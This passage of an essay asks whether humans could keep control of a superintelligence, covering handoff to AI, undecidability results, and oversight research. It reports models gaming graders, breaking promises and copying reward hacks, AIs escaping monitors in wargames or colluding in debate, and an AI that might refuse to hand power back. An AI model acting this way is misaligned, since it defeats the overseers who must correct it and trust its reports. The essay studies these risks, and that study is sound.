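The first town has a safeguard, because its residents can vote again if the school turns out badly. It may also have gained from the argument, since people often discover what they want by having to decide. Yudkowsky made some allowance for this. He wanted the AI to leave options open wherever humanity's future depended on decisions people had not yet made.

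The remaining objection is that many people want to direct their own lives, whether or not doing so improves the result. No experiment could show that they are mistaken, but they rarely give this wish unlimited weight. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, gives up all control for a few hours and doesn't feel wronged. So losing control is probably bad in itself to some degree, but most of the case against a handoff is that people would lose their insurance against bad decisions by the AI. That insurance would be worth little if people could be sure that the AI would always decide well.

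### Who would check?

The second objection is that nobody could be sure an AI was safe to trust with power, because an AI waiting for power would also behave well. Bentham's Bulldog expects methods for understanding AI to improve, and says that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. That might be true, but it doesn't help people who have to decide before then.

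Philosophical aptitude may be even harder to check. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing tests of philosophical ability. This would work while the AI was at about their level. Once it reached conclusions that none of them accepted, they could no longer tell whether it had surpassed them or made a mistake. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for ethics, and the essay concedes that ethics may not be verifiable in the way many other subjects are.

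The proposed way to tell whether a conclusion is true, and not merely one the AI prefers, is to ask the AI after getting some assurance of its aptitude. This requires people to trust the machine first, as does I. J. Good's hope that the machine would explain how to control it. Hinton suspects that people may have no alternative to believing an AI that is far superior to them, according to Teneriffa News' *Hinton auf Teneriffa* (2026).

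People could at least avoid trusting a single AI. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments require models from several companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators look for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to slip its own interests into the plan. It would do less to prevent mistakes that all the models share, which are quite likely if developers train them on similar text in similar ways.

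### Work that only seems sound

An AI could also fail people without any hidden motive. AI researchers use the word "slop" for work that looks fine on a quick review but is flawed. For example, a city might ask an AI to redesign its flood defences. If the plan is 4,000 pages long and engineers check only 100 of them, they could find no errors and miss a mistake elsewhere that is discovered only in a storm 20 years later.

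Slop would do the most damage in alignment research. An AI could sincerely want to solve alignment and still produce a solution that only looked right, to people and to itself. After a handoff, AIs would design their more powerful successors, and each generation would have to pass on its good values. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the values would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. With a 99% chance at each step, that would rise to about 90%.

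A possible reply is that people already hand power to successors they can't fully check. Every generation leaves the world to its children, and voters give power to politicians they have never met. If the first AIs were aligned, they would want their successors to be safe, and they would be better than people at checking their own work. An honest AI that couldn't make its successors safe might say so and ask for more time.

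That reply has some force, but children and politicians are human, and people have long experience of how humans go wrong. Human mistakes also tend to happen slowly enough for someone else to correct them. To hand over safely, people would have to know that the AI's work was good and that its values would survive in its descendants. Those are two of the hardest parts of the alignment problem, so a handoff can't be a way around it. Bentham's Bulldog would agree, since alignment is the first of the six conditions, but a government losing a race might not wait for alignment.

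### Taking the power back

Unlike delegation, a handoff is usually meant to be permanent. In the LessWrong exchange, a second commenter sharply distinguished losing control, even if everyone survives, from delegating without losing it. People who delegate could become more capable at their own pace and later take charge of much more.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving power with humans is also dangerous, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. A small group with obedient superintelligences might permanently impose its creed on everyone. Bentham's Bulldog therefore doubts that keeping humans in charge now, and perhaps handing power to AI later, is clearly safer than giving AI power now and perhaps returning it to humans later.

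Keeping power and handing it to AI are not alike, because handing it over is harder to reverse. People who hold power can hand it over whenever they like, but once AI holds it, they get it back only if the AI lets them or they can force it to. Waiting does have a downside, which could be very serious if people were about to do something disastrous. Without such an emergency, it makes sense to keep power for now, since that choice can be reversed later.

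The author partly accepts this, and suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, for humans to retake power. The process would work only if people had stayed in practice, like the trained crew that could still run the city's grid by hand.

The AI would also have to honour the result, and people can't guarantee that if it always does what it judges best. If people called a convention after 40 years because they disliked the AI's protections for digital minds, a morally reflective AI might conclude that giving power back would condemn billions of those minds to misery. Better moral reasoning could give it a stronger reason to refuse. Its makers could train it to keep its promise to step down regardless, but that would limit the moral reflection that was supposed to justify the handoff.

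### Free within limits

The first LessWrong commenter could imagine good futures in which a single superintelligence enforced a few hard limits, especially a ban on creating other superintelligences, and otherwise left people free. The commenter wouldn't exactly say that humans remained in control in such futures.

In the same post, Mowshowitz responds to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had criticised the phrase "loss of control". Mowshowitz grants that markets and institutions already do much that nobody directs or understands. But he argues that people still control them in the sense that matters, which is that they could change them if they wanted to strongly enough. For example, he says the investment company BlackRock would stop buying houses if a government told it to.

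By this test, people under the arrangement would control everything inside the limits, but not the limits themselves. They could choose their laws, raise taxes or abolish money. If 95% of them voted to build a second superintelligence, the vote would have no effect. A written constitution also restricts what voters can do, but they can usually amend it.

Their freedom inside the limits would depend on how much the AI interfered. The participants in *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* worried that a superintelligence could predict people well enough to make them choose whatever it preferred. At the extreme, it might steer someone to take a sip of water at 10:04:22 instead of three seconds later because the result was very slightly better. One participant proposed an AI that could manipulate people but didn't want to. It would carry out their wishes as they intended them, perhaps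 after asking them to confirm a request as drastic as destroying the universe.

Such an AI would still have to explain choices that people couldn't fully understand, and every simplification would favour some options over others. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the related point that a remote control for the universe gives its owner little power if nobody explains what the buttons do.

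So the arrangement counts as human control only if people can change the limits. But the ban on rival superintelligences is meant to stop anyone from building one out of greed or panic, and a simple majority could lift the ban for the same reasons. A rule that required three votes, held ten years apart and each passed by 80%, would be much harder to abuse and would leave the final decision with people, as long as the AI accepted the result of the third vote.

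## Whether mathematical impossibility results settle the question

The mathematical impossibility theorems are sound, but they prove something narrower than "people cannot control a superintelligence". Some researchers think they show that no safeguard, whether a locked breaker, a treaty or a rule about three votes, could hold against an AI cleverer than the people who designed the safeguard. Aguirre cites results of this kind in support of his case. If these researchers were right, there would be little point in arguing about access limits and off switches.

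### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten and then stops obviously finishes. It is harder to judge a program that searches for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and stops when it finds some. This program runs for ever only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

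In 1936 Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. Suppose there were such a procedure, called the checker. We could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text. Contrary runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about this case, so it cannot exist.

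Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can tell for every program whether its behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no procedure can tell for every possible login program whether it accepts exactly one password. But anybody can check a three-line program that compares what the user types with one stored word.

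### A perfect test for harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies Turing's result to dangerous AI. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. The paper constructs a program that first runs another program in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful. The combined program does harm only if the inner one finishes. The procedure could therefore be used to decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

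Somebody could write a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and blacks out a city if it finds one. Certifying this program as harmless would require proving the theorem. A test that worked for every program would have to settle every question of this kind.

The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. It concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. Its definition of containment is strict, because a control strategy must stop the AI whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that always stopped the AI would therefore fail if even one of the actions it blocked was harmless.

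The proof rules out a test that always gives an answer, never passes a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. People who care mainly about safety can give up the last requirement and reject any program they can't prove safe. They would reject a great many harmless programs, and would have rejected the Fermat program for 350 years. The proof doesn't show whether the programs they could accept would include anything as useful as a superintelligence.

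*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a similar limit, which is that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably, where "tractably" means with a realistic amount of computing. This helps to answer the objection that the earlier proof relies on Turing's theorem, which concerns imaginary computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, which could in principle all be checked. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and the paper shows that the limit still applies when one test has to cover every finite machine.

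Even tiny programs can be hard to predict. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. When *Superintelligence cannot be contained* came out, nobody knew which machine with five internal states was the busy beaver. The leading candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers couldn't tell whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. No single method can find the busy beaver for every size, so researchers need new methods as the machines grow, but they can still solve particular cases with enough effort.

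The paper accepts that people could tolerate a small error rate and that they already run billions of programs without proof of safety, but it argues that this probably won't be good enough for a superintelligence. It also rejects formal verification, because the technique works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a machine that helped with epidemics or poverty would need unrestricted programs and information about the whole world. This argument against verification isn't part of the theorem, and it is the most debatable step. Even if engineers couldn't verify an AI that runs a city's power grid, they might be able to verify a small program that checks the AI's commands before they reach the breakers.

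### Building from parts that are already safe

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test can work for every AI, but argue that developers don't need one. Developers could start with a few components and operations they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Similarly, someone who starts with even numbers and only adds or multiplies them will always get an even number, so there is no need to test the result.

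This also helps answer an objection based on scale. An article in Scientific American calls alignment "a fool's errand", mainly because of the number of possibilities. That number is a serious problem for testing. An AI with an input only 100 bits long would have about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years. But a proof can cover every case at once, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair.

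Melo and colleagues most want to guarantee that the AI always stops. An ordinary neural network does, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer performs a fixed amount of calculation. If a network always stops, developers can add a filter that checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any it rejects with a default known to pass. The city's engineers could have a filter reject any schedule that left a hospital without power and substitute one that kept the hospital powered. The combined system would then never issue a schedule that broke the rule, regardless of the network inside it.

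The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps choosing its next action. The loop might never end, and the filter judges one output at a time, so a series of individually acceptable schedules could still add up to something harmful. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps in one of about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one.

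*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, notes that a decidable question can still have an unfavourable answer, or one that takes too much computation to find. The filter also needs an exact rule and, as with Aguirre's formally verified systems, some rules are very hard to write down exactly. The paper therefore shows that the theorems leave room for provably safe systems, but not that anyone can build a provably safe superintelligence.

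### Whether Rice's theorem applies at all

Fox (2024) makes a more technical objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, which is that Rice's theorem covers what a machine computes but not how. For example, the theorem doesn't distinguish between two programs that produce the same list of numbers, even if one takes a second and the other takes a thousand years. That difference would matter to anyone who needed the list.

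Fox thinks many traits people want in an AI depend partly on how it works. Suppose a machine writes a secret in its memory, erases it, and then gives a harmless answer. Anyone watching its memory could have read the secret, so Fox wouldn't call the machine contained. Speed can matter too. A self-driving bus that takes an hour to decide how to avoid a cliff has not made a good decision, whatever it decides. If containment depends on such things, Rice's theorem alone can't show that testing for it is impossible.

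This corrects an overstatement, but it helps only a little. Fox proves that some traits that depend on a machine's inner workings are also undecidable, and suspects that containment may be one of them. If everything people want from an AI concerns its behaviour, Rice's theorem still applies. The proof about harm doesn't need Rice's theorem. A program that searches for numbers and blacks out a city once the search ends reveals no secrets while it runs, and no test could determine for every such program whether it will cause the blackout.

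No method can always tell whether a program will ever issue a dangerous command, but a deadline makes the question answerable. Anyone can find out whether a program will issue such a command within its first million steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps. Fox's interest in how a machine works and Melo and colleagues' insistence that it must stop both support limiting the machine in ways that make its behaviour easier to check.

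### Nobody has to accept an arbitrary machine

These theorems all concern a test that must work on any program. Fox quotes Stuart Russell's remark that this is fortunately not the task, because people are building the machines themselves and can choose designs they can check. They would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent black box, which "might as well have arrived from outer space". Russell's off-switch proposal also relies on people designing the machine.

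Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that people could in theory avoid having to deal with an arbitrary AI, but thinks they won't. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference may attract 10,000 people, and its safety workshop up to 100. If safety researchers are therefore 1% of the field, and each is ten times as productive as any other researcher, they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary one.

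Attendance at a workshop is a poor measure of how a company designs its products, and the calculation assumes that everyone who stayed away would ignore safety. It also uses the word "arbitrary" too loosely. In the theorems, it means any program, including those written to defeat the test. A careless company's AI would still be one particular program, and people could put a filter around it. But Yampolskiy is right that being free to choose a checkable design doesn't mean a company will choose one. Fox calls current understanding of the most advanced systems "pathetic", and Erden finds their inner workings incomprehensible. That lack of understanding is a bigger obstacle today than undecidability, though unlike undecidability it might shrink.

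### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy also offers his own proof. Suppose an AI must follow every order exactly, and somebody orders it to disobey. Obeying would mean disobeying, and disobeying would also break the order, so perfect control by explicit orders is impossible.

This proof is valid, but it applies too broadly. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that the same proof applies to controlling people, and even to controlling oneself. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey me!" at a recruit has given an order that can't be obeyed, but hasn't lost control of the army.

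Yampolskiy's wider argument is that people must trade control against safety. *On Controllability of AI* illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
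- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

The more a self-driving car uses its own judgement, the safer its passenger may be, but the less the passenger decides. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". The trade-off is real at the extremes, but few passengers would feel they had lost control of a car that stopped on the hard shoulder. His conclusion follows only if people demand complete safety and complete control with 100% certainty.

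He does demand that, because he thinks partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept, however, that the theorems rule out only perfect guarantees and that probabilistic ones are still possible. They ask how strong a probabilistic guarantee would have to be.

### Ashby's law

Another argument comes from cybernetics. Chin and colleagues' account of control includes requisite variety, the idea that a controller needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the law that "only variety can destroy variety" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

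Suppose a machine has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C. Depending on the weather, the greenhouse would otherwise be at 10, 15, 20 or 25°C. A machine with four settings can correct for all four kinds of weather, but a machine with only two can't.

| Temperature without the machine | With four settings (+10, +5, 0, -5) | With two settings (+5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 20°C | 15°C |
| 15°C | 20°C | 20°C |
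| 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| 25°C | 20°C | 25°C |

No other pair of settings would solve the problem, because the machine would have to respond in the same way to two different kinds of weather, and the results would differ. Yampolskiy applies this to AI, arguing that a superintelligence could do an almost unlimited number of things, while people have far fewer responses and can't model something so much more intelligent than themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy list perfect information and infinite speed among the conditions of Ashby's proof, so overseers who were slow or poorly informed would do even worse than the law suggests.

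But the gardener could also fit insulation and blinds. If these kept the greenhouse at either 15 or 20°C whatever the weather, two settings would be enough. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this in its formula, V(E) ≥ V(D) - V(R) - K, where V(E) is the variety left in the outcome, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the responses, and K is the variety that buffering removes. Four kinds of weather amount to two bits of variety and two settings to one bit, so without buffering at least one bit remains. If insulation removes that bit, the variety in the outcome can fall to zero.

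Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on access serve the same purpose as the insulation. The AI that runs the grid might have any number of plans, but if the breakers accept only "raise", "lower" and "hold", the engineers need to prepare for only those three commands and don't need to understand every plan behind them.

The buffering weakens as people ask more of the AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions a proposal to let an AI answer only yes-or-no questions. A single answer has two possibilities, but a series of 20 has more than a million, and a written report has vastly more. Ashby's law therefore makes it very hard to control a superintelligence that people use for everything, but not necessarily one connected to the world through a few narrow channels.

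### Perpetual motion and perpetual safety

Ashby compared the law with the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things such as perpetual motion but turned out to be very useful to engineers. Yampolskiy uses perpetual motion to make a gloomier point in a 2024 remark that opens *Designing for perpetual control*. He says that AI keeps learning and rewriting its own code, so anyone who promises permanent control is promising a "perpetual safety device" that makes every new version as safe as the last.

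The comparison has a sensible argument behind it, because even a small yearly risk becomes a large one over enough years. If there is a constant 1% chance each year that humans lose control for good, the chance that they still have it after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a thousand years, the chance is practically zero.

But the risk may not stay constant. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance of keeping control is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never falls below about 81%. In the long run, this is far safer than a constant 1% annual risk, even though the first-year risk is ten times higher.

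Loss of control can also be almost certain in the long run even if the risk falls every year. If the risk is 10% in the first year, 10%/2 in the second, 10%/3 in the third and so on, the chance of keeping control slowly approaches zero.

| Yearly chance that control fails | Still in control after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
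| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 59% | 47% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real risk. They show that permanent control is possible only if the yearly risk falls fast enough for its total over all future years to be finite. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky making much the same point. He wrote that to prove an AI can't keep its goals stable, somebody would have to show that it can't rewrite itself many times while keeping the cumulative chance of failure low. None of the theorems about testing arbitrary programs shows this.

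The comparison with perpetual motion fails here because the laws of thermodynamics together rule out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law sets a minimum yearly risk of losing control. The risk might fall as people learn from small failures, or as each trustworthy AI helps check the next. It might also stay level or rise, because every new version would bring untested abilities, and people might grow careless after some years without incident.

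A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* argues that the same reasoning applies to humanity's control over itself, because humanity is also a perpetual learning machine. The commenter still thinks that less intelligent beings couldn't control far more intelligent ones for long. But if people needed to stay in control for only ten years while they looked for something better, a constant 1% risk of losing control each year would still leave them about a 90% chance of keeping it.

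## Whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems

To stay in control for even ten years, people would have to check the work of AI systems that outperform them. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight, and most use a weaker, trusted AI to help judge a stronger, untrusted one. Researchers have begun to measure how well this works, but only with systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

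### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. It rates both sides with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating is d points lower than its opponent's, its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). That gives 50% when the ratings are equal, 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind.

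The games were:

- Mafia: five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly working against them.
- Debate: a judge reads an argument between two AIs defending opposite answers, then picks one.
- Backdoor Code: an overseer inspects a program for a flaw that another AI has hidden in it.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third AI narrates the story and decides whether it escaped.

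Engels and colleagues compared each model's general rating, based on how people rank chatbots' answers, with its rating in each role of each game to see which side gained more from general capability. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the overseer and did almost nothing for its opponent. In Mafia, it helped both sides, though the villagers gained more. In Backdoor Code, the AI hiding the flaw gained more than the inspector.

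Ability also stops helping once a player is perfect. Two perfect noughts-and-crosses players always draw, however intelligent they are. If an oversight task had such a ceiling, a superintelligence would have no advantage over an overseer that had reached it. Engels and colleagues found a ceiling in a simple counting game, but assumed there was none in their predictions for the four oversight games.

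### A chain of overseers

People could try to supervise a much stronger system in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a model stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. The result then depends on how many points of advantage the game gives an overseer against an equally capable system.

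| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Using a chain of overseers makes oversight worse in an even game and helps only if the game already favours the overseer. Designing tasks that are easy to oversee therefore matters more than adding stages to the chain.

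With a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain for each game would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell as the gap grew. By comparison, they note that American regulators want a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year.

Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer playing the others at random almost never wins. A rate of 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance. Debate also relies on the two AIs opposing each other, and advanced AIs might cooperate to mislead the judge.

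These percentages don't estimate the chance that people could control a superintelligence. The models played only single stages, and the researchers calculated the results for a chain by assuming that the stages were independent. They also told the models to deceive, so the games measured how well a model could deceive, not whether it would do so without being told. An AI that escapes in a story might fail to escape from a real computer. Nobody knows how many points above people a superintelligence would score, or whether the lines fitted to models from around 2024 would stay straight that far up.

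### Helping the overseer

A weak overseer may find it easier to criticise an answer than to decide whether it is right. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it.

The revisions were usually better. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weak model solved only 24 by itself, but its criticism raised the strong model's score from 43 to 45. On a test of following instructions, the strong model's score rose from 62% to 72%. On hard science questions it rose only from 50.5% to 52%, but when the strong model had 16 tries at each question, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 84% to 90%.

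Some of this gain probably came from giving the strong model a second attempt. Jin and colleagues also tested the worst criticism they could find, such as comments that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the instruction test, with 16 tries, the strong model still scored 88% with these comments, compared with 78% with no criticism and 91% with ordinary criticism. But on the science questions, the worst criticism eliminated the whole gain.

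They then trained strong models on the helpful criticism, and the models improved further. They identified helpful criticism by checking whether the revised answers were correct, but the overseers of a superintelligence would often have no answers to check against. The models in the experiments were also trying to do well, whereas a system that wanted to mislead its critic could ignore the advice. The result is therefore better evidence that weak overseers can help a cooperative AI than that they can catch one trying to mislead them.

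People seem to be poor at catching even an honest AI's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. They got about 56% right before talking to it and 71% afterwards. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

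More time and effort didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 paid freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching an AI's answers online, half of them with AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers with the suggestions got 73% right, those without got 74%, and the AI alone again got 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when they were wrong. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and these participants had good reason to believe the AI.

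In the first study, half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This seemed to help, as they did better than the other half on the questions the AI had got wrong. The result gives some support for debate, although their overall score wasn't significantly higher. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

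### Who still understands the work?

In companies that build AI, human overseers may have too much work to check before the work becomes too hard for them to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. Here, "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request. A person supervised, corrected and approved the work, which is possible without understanding how the result works.

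Some staff at leading AI companies say they no longer closely follow the work their AI does. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are individual remarks, and no leading company has published measurements of how well its staff understand what its AI produces.

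Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects, where review records are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but they wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines reviewed as before. For changes made with AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of its earlier level. Reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes with automated tools, the share of changes that anyone reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%.

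Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since clean code needs fewer of them. Companies may also review their own code more carefully than volunteers do. Still, the pattern matches what *The Responsibility Vacuum* predicts will happen when decisions arrive faster than people can check them.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test the people instead of the code. An auditor would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such a test, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

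No company has tried the proposed audits yet. They also wouldn't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. Staff could pass by understanding the program that trains a model while knowing little about the model it produces. The proposal would have its greatest effect if AI began doing research that no human could follow. That research would fail every audit, and a company that kept to the rules would have to stop using it, though its rivals might continue.

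### Do today's systems want what their overseers want?

Overseers would have an easier job if the AI shared their aims, but good behaviour is weak evidence that it does. For example, an AI that runs a power grid well might care only about the number of complaints.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether a model follows its developers' wishes or just aims to score well. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty but that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task by any means. The other copy learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model mainly follows its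 developers' wishes, and the second should be more honest if it mainly aims to satisfy the grader.

The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It couldn't complete the task without breaking the promise. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
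|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even though OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. The gap between the two beliefs had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The same thing happened in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports, and with trivial matters of programming style. On style, the grader's influence grew during training while the other authorities' influence changed much less.

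*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text showed that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

Training a model to cheat made it adapt more to the grader's preferences in general. One open model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 points to 86 after this training, while another's rose only from 2 to 15.

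This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader, but it comes from a single run that OpenAI carried out without safety training. It doesn't show how the released version of o3 would behave. The tasks were also short. The 9% figure is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that a model like this will behave honestly as long as it expects honesty to be rewarded. The problem arises when nobody is grading it, or when the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good. People overseeing a superintelligence would often be unable to tell the difference.

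Oversight could also fail if AI systems learned bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

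Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions, and 94% of those who saw a cheat that had passed the test went on to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected work still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

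Other results were more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate cheat successfully. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating down to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem. In a smaller experiment, however, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't.

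Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they cast doubt on any plan that relies on many AI overseers making independent mistakes. Suppose five AI reviewers check a dangerous change, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, all five will approve it once in 100,000 times. If the first still has a 10% chance, but each of the others has a 94% chance of copying its approval, all five will approve it about 8% of the time. Vaid's reviewer was far more reliable than the agents it reviewed, so real reviewers might copy one another less often. A company could also stop them from seeing each other's verdicts.

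### From these models to a superintelligence

None of these percentages would apply to a superintelligence. Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI model behaved completely differently in the same experiment, so there is little reason to expect a far more capable system to behave like either. The methods may not work on such a system either. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their technique will work on future models, which might detect that their beliefs had been planted. Some current models already recognise simpler versions of the test and give the answer the testers appear to want.

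The problem behind the results would probably carry over to superintelligence. An overseer can reward only what it can see, and the gap between good work and work that looks good should widen as the work gets harder to check. A company could narrow that gap by training its models on tasks with verifiable results, but it would eventually want to use a superintelligence for work it couldn't check.

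Even poor oversight might be enough if an AI had to get past it many times. If an overseer catches only 10% of harmful actions, an AI that needs one such action to escape will usually succeed. But if it needs 20, and the overseer's chance of catching each is independent of the rest, there is an 88% chance that it will be caught at least once. Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on access would help, because an AI with little access has to take more steps to do serious harm. People would also have to act on the first warning, before the AI completed the remaining steps.

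How long people keep control also depends on how quickly new generations of AI arrive. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a "control half-life", the time after which people have an even chance of having lost control. If each generation brought a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the half-life would be between six and seven generations. That would be more than six years if a new generation arrived every year, but less than seven months if one arrived every month.

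## How much time humans would have to act

People can correct a mistake only if they notice it, agree on a remedy and carry it out before the mistake becomes permanent. Whether they can do so depends a great deal on how long takeoff lasts. If a new generation of AI arrived every month, people would have to find and fix the faults in each one before the next replaced it.

Suppose the engineers who run a city's power grid need two weeks to notice that their AI is misbehaving, four weeks to agree on a remedy and eight weeks to install it. They could do this about 37 times during a ten-year takeoff, but a six-week takeoff would end just as they agreed on the remedy, before they could install it.

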